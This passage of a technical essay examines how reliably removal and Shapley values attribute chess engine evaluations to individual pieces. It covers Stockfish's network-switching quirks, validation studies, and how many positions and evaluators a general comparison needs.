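| 2 | 9 to 12 | +1.25 |
| 3 | 13 to 16 | +1.25 |
| 4 | 17 to 20 | +1.29 |
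| 5 | 21 to 24 | +1.60 |
| 6 | 25 to 28 | +1.54 |
| 7 | 29 to 32 | −1.37 |

No removal from this board could cause the gap of nearly three pawns between sub-networks 6 and 7. With 24 pieces left, the program uses sub-network 5, which scores the full board almost the same as sub-network 6 does. Sub-network 7 was trained on boards with at least 29 pieces, where a White queen on d8 or a Black pawn on h4 is rare. Nearly all of the gap comes from the direct path, which has separate values for each sub-network. The table doesn't show how large the gap would be on a natural board with 29 pieces.

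The effect on the removal values can be calculated. Write *E*₅ and *E*₆ for the scores of the two sub-networks. Then

*v*ₓ = [*E*₆(*P*) − *E*₅(*P*)] + [*E*₅(*P*) − *E*₅(*P* \ *x*)]

The first bracket is the effect of the switch, 1.54 − 1.60 = −0.06. It is the same for every piece, so the switch lowers all 23 values by 0.06 without changing their order. The switch matters more when comparing positions, because a knight's value includes a switch on a board of 25 pieces but not on a board of 26. Stockfish 14.1 prints these scores too, so researchers can get the first bracket from its output and subtract it.

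Shapley values involve many more switches. The program changes sub-network six times as the 23 pieces of Sobczyk's position are added to the kings one by one, so each piece triggers a switch in 6 of every 23 orders, about 26%. The sampling spreads the resulting jumps in evaluation over all the pieces, which keeps them from distorting the ranking but adds noise.

### The second network in Stockfish 16.1 to 18

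Stockfish 16.1 added a separate, smaller network to save time on positions that the release announcement called "easily decided". A reply on the developers' behalf in a Lichess forum thread explained that the program chooses between the networks by material alone. In Stockfish's source code from 2025, the program uses the smaller network when the material difference exceeds 962 internal units, about 4.6 pawns at 208 units each. If the smaller network's score is within 236 units of zero, the program scores the position again with the large one.

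Under this rule, which network evaluates the position can depend on which piece is removed. The code values a knight at 781 units, a bishop at 825, a rook at 1,276 and a queen at 2,538. If material is level, the large network still evaluates the position after a knight or bishop is removed, but the small one takes over after a rook or queen is removed. If White is already a knight ahead, removing a Black pawn raises the difference to 989 and triggers the switch, but removing a White pawn doesn't.

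Tang and colleagues found ordinary values for knights and bishops but very low ones for rooks and queens, and this rule separates the pieces in the same way. They used Stockfish 17, so the second network could have contributed to the difference. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the removal values that Stockfish's "eval" command printed for the starting position also put the rook only slightly above the bishop, and the command uses the large network for all of them.

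The same doubt applies to Spinnato's comparison of Stockfish 17.1 with Leela. By a rough count that ignores pawns, about half of the boards in his sample for that position would exceed the limit, so the comparison is partly between Leela and Stockfish's smaller network. The effect on the values may be modest, because one side is winning easily on most of those boards and either network would give an expected score near 0 or 1.

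Stockfish 19 dropped the small network, which its developers said had underperformed in some positions, but version 19 also differs in many other ways. A cleaner test is to compile version 17.1 or 18 with the limit for switching to the small network set so high that the program never uses it, and compare the results with those of the normal program.

The corresponding switch in version 14.1 is between the network and the handcrafted formula. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210526-2321* (2021) records that the developers raised the switch's limit from 682 to 800.

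Even with one network, the ordinary evaluation includes adjustments unrelated to any piece. The 2025 code reduces a score by n/212 of its value, where n is the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move. In Sobczyk's FEN, n is 11, which would reduce the score by about 5%. If a script resets the counter to zero when it removes a piece, every removal value will include that 5%.

### Do attributions find the pieces that matter?

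A method can pass all these checks and still rank the pieces badly. Pálsson and Björnsson tested this in Breakthrough, a board game in which each side has two rows of identical pieces and wins by getting one to the far side. They trained an AlphaZero-style network, used seven methods to rank the pieces of the player to move, and removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked piece. Then they had the program finish the game against itself.

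Pálsson's thesis gives the share of games won in nine groups of positions, from nearly lost to nearly won. Averaged over the groups, the results are:

| Method | Games won without the highest-ranked piece | Games won without the lowest-ranked piece |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 32% | 47% |
| Shapley values, sampled | 33% | 54% |
| LIME | 33% | 53% |
| DeepLIFT | 33% | 47% |
| Integrated gradients | 34% | 46% |
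| Gradient SHAP | 34% | 53% |
| Plain gradient | 44% | 51% |

The player won 50% of the time with no piece removed. LIME fits a weighted sum to the scores of many boards with random pieces missing. The last four methods use the network's internal calculations.

Removal and Shapley values were equally good at finding an important piece, but Shapley values were better at finding one that the player could do without. A removal value depends on the network's score for a single altered board, so the piece with the lowest value may often be one whose removal leaves a board that the network scores wrongly. Shapley values average over many boards, which makes that less likely. Players even won slightly more often without the piece that Shapley values ranked lowest. Pálsson suggests that removing an unimportant piece may help the player avoid a position where any move does harm.

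Because this test removes pieces, it favours methods that do the same. Pálsson and Björnsson therefore added a test that leaves the board unchanged. They took the piece that went on to win the game and measured how much importance each method had given it four half-moves earlier. Of the seven methods, LIME and Shapley values did best and removal did worst. Removal probably did badly because a second piece could often have won instead, so removing the first changed little, as with the two rooks guarding the back row.

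A third test repeatedly removed the lowest-ranked piece until none were left. Players guided by Shapley values or LIME kept their winning chances longest.

Breakthrough suits these methods better than chess does because it has no kings to expose and only one type of piece, so altered boards look more like real ones. The results support using Shapley values alongside removal values in chess, but they don't show how accurate either would be there.

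### Checkmates with a known explanation

Mücke and Pfahler used chess to test explanation methods. They took 30 million positions from games on Lichess, a third of them checkmates, a third checks and a third neither, and marked the squares that explain each label. For a checkmate, these are the squares of the pieces without which it would no longer be mate. They trained a network to tell the three kinds apart, which it did with 99.02% accuracy. They then measured how far the output of several explanation methods, which did not include Shapley values, lay from the marked squares.

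For checkmates, the result depends heavily on how one measures distance:

| Method | Euclidean distance | Correlation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Removal (feature ablation) | 10.22 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.78 | 0.30 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, first layer | 3.01 | 0.41 |
| Saliency map | 14.17 | 0.53 |

Euclidean distance depends on the size of the numbers. The marked squares count as 1 and the rest as 0, so a method that gives every essential piece a value of 5 scores badly even though it has found exactly the right pieces. Correlation distance does not depend on scale, and removal is almost perfect on that measure. Mücke and Pfahler conclude that Guided Grad-CAM came closest overall, but the second column makes this hard to accept for checkmates.

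Removal's success is also expected, because Mücke and Pfahler defined the right answer by removal. If two pieces guard the same escape square, removing either one still leaves the king in checkmate, so neither counts as essential for guarding that square. The test shows that the network had learned which pieces make a checkmate, but it can't show whether removal divides the credit better than Shapley values do.

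In positions without check, the marked squares are those the opponent controls, and no method came close to matching them. Many of these squares are empty, and a method that removes pieces from the board can't assign a value to an empty square. An open file or a hole in a pawn structure can therefore only show up in the values of the pieces around it.

### Objections to Shapley values

Critics' first objection to Shapley explanations is that they depend on inputs that could never occur. Two networks could give identical scores to every position a game can reach and still get different Shapley values, because their scores differ on impossible positions. A reader would mistake this for a difference in how the networks value pieces, although both would play the same chess.

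Defenders reply that the evaluator is a function that accepts any board, and that the explanation describes that function. This is also easier to defend in chess than in most subjects because, as Pálsson points out, a game position with a piece missing is usually still a valid position, whereas a photograph of a cat with its head deleted is just a damaged photograph. The reply is convincing for the formula, whose terms mean the same thing on every board, but weaker for a network, whose scores on boards far from its training data may follow no heuristic.

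Another reply is to change the method so that it uses only realistic boards. Instead of leaving a square empty, the program could fill the missing part of the board with pieces from similar games and average the scores. But this can give credit to pieces that the evaluator ignores, which is arguably worse for comparing evaluators than using impossible boards. For example, suppose an evaluator counts only queens. In games, a side that still has both rooks is more likely to have its queen too. When the queen is hidden, the rooks make the filled-in board more likely to include one, which raises the average score, so the method gives the rooks credit.

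Averaging can also hide how a piece's value depends on other pieces. Suppose a White pawn is worth +100 when Black's queen is on the board, because it shelters the king, and −100 when the queen is gone, because it blocks a rook. The queen comes before the pawn in half of all orders, so the pawn's Shapley value is 0. Its removal value in the actual position, where the queen is present, is +100, so a reader who saw only the Shapley value would wrongly think that the pawn didn't matter.

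The remedy is to report pairs as well as single pieces. For pieces *i* and *j*, the joint effect on a coalition *S* is

*v*(*S* with both) − *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S* with *j*) + *v*(*S*)

The joint effect is 100 − (−100) = 200 for the pawn and the queen, once the queen's own value cancels, and 242 − 76 − 45 = 121 for the knight and rook in the king-safety example. Averaging the joint effect over coalitions gives an interaction value for the pair, which the library shapiq can compute. The list of values is longer, though, since 20 pieces form 190 pairs. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their removal values also ignore interactions, so switching to removal doesn't answer this objection.

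A third complaint is that different methods give different answers, with no agreed way to choose between them. In Breakthrough, removal matched Shapley values on one test and came last on another. The two methods measure different things, so they should give different values when pieces depend on each other. When each piece always adds the same amount to a term, the methods must give the same values for that term, and any difference means there is an error.

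Spinnato responds to the objections by recommending that the values be treated as teaching aids that help players develop intuition, and he warns against reading them as causes. This advice is reasonable for a player studying one position, but it doesn't help someone who wants to claim that a formula overvalues rooks, because that claim is about what the evaluator does.

### What to ask of a published comparison

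A reader who meets a claim that two evaluators value a piece differently can ask for these checks:

1. The method returns the correct values for a material count and for at least one term that depends on two pieces.
2. The report names the network that scored each board, including any second network, and corrects removal values that involve a switch of sub-network.
3. The difference is still there on boards with only a few pieces missing.
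4. The report gives the share of illegal boards and the result under another rule for scoring them.
5. Moving the piece to a poor square changes the two scores in the way the values predict.
6. The difference is larger than the one between the formula and a network trained to copy it, and larger than the one between two networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

Check 5 needs only four static scores per piece, two from each evaluator, and no sampling. Check 6 takes the most work because it requires training new networks, but it is the only check that measures how large a difference can be when the evaluators' priorities are the same.

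## How many positions a general claim needs

Suppose a comparison passes every check in the previous section and finds that the handcrafted formula values a certain White rook 0.06 higher than the network does. That supports a statement about one rook. A researcher usually wants to say more, either that the formula values rooks more highly in general or that handcrafted evaluators do. These claims need different evidence:

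| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| These two evaluators value this rook differently | Repeated runs on this position |
| These two evaluators value rooks differently in general | Many positions from many games |
| Handcrafted and neural evaluators value rooks differently | Many positions and several evaluators of each kind |

It is easy to make a broader claim than the positions support. Spinnato compared Stockfish with Leela in a single position and suggested that such comparisons help in understanding engines' strategic priorities. But a priority is a pattern across positions, which one position can't show. The 100,000 positions in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* are plenty to support claims about such patterns, at least for average values. They provide little evidence about handcrafted and neural evaluators in general, because all of them are used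 to compare the same formula with the same network.

### Positions that aren't a fair sample

Positions chosen as teaching examples are a poor guide to positions in general. A trapped rook makes a good example because its value is unusual, so a sample of such positions shows only how two evaluators treat rooks with unusual values.

Computational limits also skew the sample. Spinnato's practical limit is about 14 pieces besides the kings, while positions in Tang and colleagues' grandmaster games average 21 to 23. A sample limited to 14 consists mostly of endgames, so its results support claims about endgames rather than about chess positions in general.

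Keeping only positions with matching verdicts narrows the sample again, though less obviously, because it removes positions in which a difference in piece values changes the verdict. Suppose the formula counts every rook as 5 pawns, the network counts it as 5.5, and their evaluations are otherwise identical. When both sides have two rooks, the extra half-pawns cancel and the verdicts match. When White has a rook against a bishop and a pawn, the verdicts differ by half a pawn, or 0.046 in expected score near equality. That exceeds the tolerance of 0.03, so the researcher drops the position.

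Positions where the evaluators' verdicts match are still the right ones for testing whether evaluators can agree for different reasons. A claim about rooks in general also needs the positions where the verdicts don't match, with the two groups reported separately. Using only matched verdicts can exclude many cases. In Thackshanaramana's main experiment, all five models made the same prediction in only 68.3% of cases, and the comparison of explanations left out the rest.

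### The largest gap on the board

Readers of a piece-by-piece comparison look first at the largest difference, but one piece will show the largest difference even when all the differences are pure noise. If 14 pieces have independent, normally distributed errors, the largest error is on average about two standard deviations from zero. The chance that at least one piece passes the usual 5% significance test is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%.

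Sampling error further weakens the evidence from Spinnato's position. On the more cautious of the two earlier estimates, it was about 0.026 for each difference. With 16 pieces, noise of that size would typically produce a gap of about 0.05 somewhere on the board, which is close to the largest gap he singled out, 0.06.

Rankings of chess openings have the same problem. For *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026), Flick, Jensen and colleagues had a weakened Stockfish play 290 games with each of ten first moves at each of three strength settings. They calculated that ten equally good moves would typically show a gap of about 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest win rates. If the moves' true win rates had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the move leading after 290 games would be the best one only 44% of the time. Raising that to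 80% would take about 5,000 games per move.

The worst of the ten first moves in their data, 1.d3, won 40.0% of its games, against 46.9% for the other nine. The difference was statistically significant even after a correction for having picked the worst move. In new games, 1.d3 won 37.4% and the others 40.0%, so the deficit shrank from 6.9 points to 2.6. The new test neither confirmed a deficit nor ruled out one as large as the first. A researcher who notices that two evaluators disagree most about a particular feature, such as knights on the edge of the board, should expect similar shrinkage. The idea should be tested on positions other than those that suggested it.

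### From positions to games

For a claim about rooks in general, the natural quantity is the average difference. In each position, subtract the network's value for a rook from the formula's, counting from the side of the rook's owner so that a positive result means the formula values it more. If there are several rooks, average them first, so that each position supplies one number. With *n* independent positions and a standard deviation *s* between their differences, the 95% interval extends this far on each side of the average:

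half-width = *t* · *s* / √*n*

The multiplier *t* is 2.78 for five positions and falls to 1.96 for large samples. Nobody seems to have published *s* for a formula and a network, so this example assumes 0.10 in expected score. With five positions, the margin of error is then 2.78 × 0.10 / √5 = 0.12. If the average difference were +0.06, the interval would run from −0.06 to +0.18, and the researcher couldn't say which evaluator values rooks more.

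To get the half-width down to 0.01 takes

*n* = (1.96 × 0.10 / 0.01)² ≈ 384

independent positions. The answer depends heavily on the assumed spread: if *s* were 0.05, 96 would do. A pilot sample of a few dozen games would give a usable estimate.

Positions from one game aren't independent, though. They share a pawn structure and most of their pieces, and a rook shut in behind its king on move 20 is often still there on move 24. Tests of language models have the same problem when several questions refer to one passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains the extreme case: if the results within a group are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as a single observation. Between the extremes, the required sample grows by a factor called the design effect:

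design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) · *r*

Here *m* is the number of positions taken from each game, and *r* is the correlation between differences from the same game. With 20 positions per game and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 384 positions become about 2,570, from about 130 games. Other choices of *m* give:

| Positions per game | Design effect | Positions needed | Games needed |
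|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 384 | 384 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 845 | 169 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 2,574 | 129 |
| 79 | 24.4 | 9,374 | 119 |

Going from 20 positions per game to 79 nearly quadruples the scoring work and reduces the number of games needed by ten. Even with unlimited positions from each game, the researcher would need about 115 games (384 × 0.3). Since game records are free and scoring takes time, it makes sense to use more games and fewer positions from each.

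The last row is Tang and colleagues' dataset of Carlsen's games, which has 549,410 positions, or about 79 per game. If the correlation were 0.3 there too, those positions would be equivalent to about 22,000 independent ones. That's plenty for an average over all rooks, but the number would fall quickly for something rarer, such as rooks on the seventh rank in endgames. Different games can also share positions. Tang and colleagues assigned each whole game to either the training set or the test set, but 6 to 8% of the test positions still appeared in the training set because many games begin with the same opening.

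The correlation of 0.3 is also an assumption. It should describe the differences between evaluators, not the piece values themselves, because two evaluators might both give a trapped rook a low value throughout a game while the difference between them varies at random. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured such correlations for nine pairs of language models on a test with 14 subjects and about 859 questions per subject. The median correlation was only 0.001, which gave a design effect of 1.88. One pair had a correlation of 0.036, which raised the design effect to 31.5 because the groups were so large. The correlation therefore has to be estimated from the data, separately for each pair of evaluators.

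With static scores, computing exact Shapley values for a position with 20 pieces takes about ten seconds, so 2,574 positions would take about seven and a half hours per evaluator. At Spinnato's five minutes per position, they would take about nine days.

### Differences between evaluators of the same kind

A narrow interval can establish that a formula and a network differ, but not that the difference has anything to do with one being a formula and the other a network. For that, a researcher has to know how far apart two evaluators of the same kind would be. Three comparisons are cheap enough to include in any study:

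- the same evaluator run twice
- the same program with two different time limits
- two versions of the same evaluator, such as the networks in Stockfish 14 and 14.1, each on its own fitted scale

All three baselines should use the same positions and the same statistic as the main comparison. This matters most when the statistic is the average absolute gap, because noise then doesn't cancel. If sampling error gives each difference a standard deviation of 0.013, two identical evaluators will show an average absolute gap of about 0.010, and adding positions won't bring it closer to zero. A gap between a formula and a network counts only to the extent that it exceeds the largest baseline.

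The baseline also has to vary something that can change the result. Static removal values are the same on every run, so running them twice only tests the script. In Thackshanaramana's study, retraining a tree-based model with a new random seed gave an agreement of exactly 1.000, which the paper presents as proof that training randomness explains none of its results. But at the default settings the study used, the seed randomises practically nothing in that kind of model.

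Sampled Shapley values change from run to run. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same predictions of the same models five times each. For a network that predicts credit problems, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in 96 to 97% of runs. Each run used a new random set of example data to fill in the missing features. Chess runs should agree better because they don't need this step: a missing piece leaves an empty square. Hwang and colleagues also found that tiny changes often reordered features with nearly equal values, which suggests comparing the sizes of values as well as their ranks.

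Results can be hard to reproduce when the search is limited by time. Flick and colleagues repeated their games with the same version of Stockfish and the same limit of 10 milliseconds per move, but on a different computer and with a newly written program to run the games. At the weakest setting, draws rose from 1.1% to 18.8%. In later studies they limited the number of positions searched instead, because that limit doesn't depend on processor speed. A comparison of piece values obtained by search should also limit positions instead of time.

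### Networks trained alike

The most demanding baseline is the retrained network already recommended. Several more studies outside chess have compared the explanations of networks trained the same way. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) retrained image classifiers with a new seed or a new order of the training data, and reported an average consistency of about 33%. To measure consistency, they trained a second program to tell which network an explanation came from. Consistency is low when that program succeeds. Small but systematic differences are enough for it to succeed, so 33% doesn't mean that the explanations shared a third of their content.

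*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) gives a more direct figure. On a credit-risk dataset, networks of similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features. The paper also proves that two networks can assign every input to the same class but respond completely differently to small changes in the input. The proof relies on class labels, which hide the networks' underlying numerical outputs. Chess evaluators output numerical scores, and two evaluators that agreed on the score of every board, including boards with pieces missing, would have identical removal and Shapley values. The theorem therefore shows why agreeing that "White is better" is a weak standard, but it doesn't apply to evaluators whose scores agree closely on all the boards involved.

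Retraining a network doesn't always change feature importances more than rerunning the explanation does. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), five networks trained with different seeds gave feature importances that varied far more than those from five explanations of a single network. Hwang and colleagues generally found the same on small datasets, but on large ones rerunning the explanation generally caused more variation. Chess networks train on enormous datasets, which might make their piece values fairly stable, but this is a guess.

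The closest evidence from chess is about move preferences. When McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero from four different seeds, some of the networks preferred to answer the Ruy Lopez opening with 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence, and others with 3...a6. Both are good moves, so the networks may have evaluated the positions almost identically. None of these studies measured piece values in retrained chess networks.

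Averages over many positions may change less with retraining than explanations of single positions. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that the importance maps of individual images change with the training seed, but finds that correlations between models' maps, computed over many images, stay stable when the models are retrained. If the same is true in chess, a claim about rooks in general could still hold after retraining, even though the claim about one rook on f6 didn't.

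### Why more positions can't settle the third claim

Suppose that the average value of a rook varies between evaluators of the same kind, with a standard deviation of 0.02. With *k* formulas and *k* networks, and so many positions that they add no error of their own, the 95% interval for the difference between the kinds is roughly

half-width = 1.96 × 0.02 × √(2/*k*)

With one handcrafted and one neural evaluator, the uncertainty from the choice of evaluators is 0.055. Testing a million positions wouldn't reduce it, and the researcher couldn't even calculate it, because a single formula doesn't show how much formulas vary. Five evaluators of each type reduce the uncertainty to about 0.03, after allowing for the small number of evaluators. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 31 of each type.

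Versions of one program don't count as separate evaluators. The formulas in Stockfish 12 and 14.1 are nearly the same, and Stockfish's networks learned partly from Leela's scores. Older programs such as Crafty and Fruit have their own formulas. Retraining one neural design from several seeds captures only part of the variation, so a claim about neural evaluators in general also needs different designs and training data. Averaging the piece values of several retrained networks would at least keep a single unusual seed from determining the result for a design. Black and colleagues found that combining networks in this way roughly doubled the agreement between explanations.

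Thackshanaramana's figures suggest that the networks may need more of the effort. Linear models agreed with one another at 0.827 on average, compared with 0.552 for neural networks. But those linear models were all fitted to the same data, whereas different people, with different ideas about what matters, wrote the formulas in chess programs.

To analyse such a study, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) offers a suitable starting point, a model that splits each score into an overall average, an effect of the system tested, an effect of the group of questions and a remainder. For chess, the groups are games, and the model needs one more term for the kind of evaluator:

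piece value = average + kind + evaluator + game + remainder

The analysis has to treat the evaluators as a sample of handcrafted and neural evaluators in general. If it treats them as the only ones of interest, it will produce a narrow interval that applies only to those programs.

### A protocol

1. Write down the claim before computing any values: which piece, which evaluators, which unit, and which direction the difference should take. A public registry is better than a private draft.
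2. Draw games at random and take the same number of positions from each stage of the game, without duplicates. Under the assumptions above, five positions from each of four stages in about 170 games would give an interval of ±0.01 for every stage, if all the games lasted long enough.
3. Hold back half of the games, keeping each game whole. Use the other half to look for patterns and to estimate the spread and the correlation.
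4. Test the claim once on the games held back. Plan for a smaller effect than the first half suggested. Flick and colleagues had about a 70% chance of confirming the 1.d3 deficit if it was as large as it first appeared, but only 36% if it was four points.
5. Run the baseline comparisons on the same positions.
6. Report the average difference with an interval that allows for clustering by game, and give the number of games as well as the number of positions.
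7. List the positions that failed, by piece and by reason: illegal boards, checks, crashes and unmatched verdicts. If 5% of the rooks have no value, and the evaluators differ by 0.20 more on those than on the rest, the average is off by 0.01, as much as the whole margin of error.
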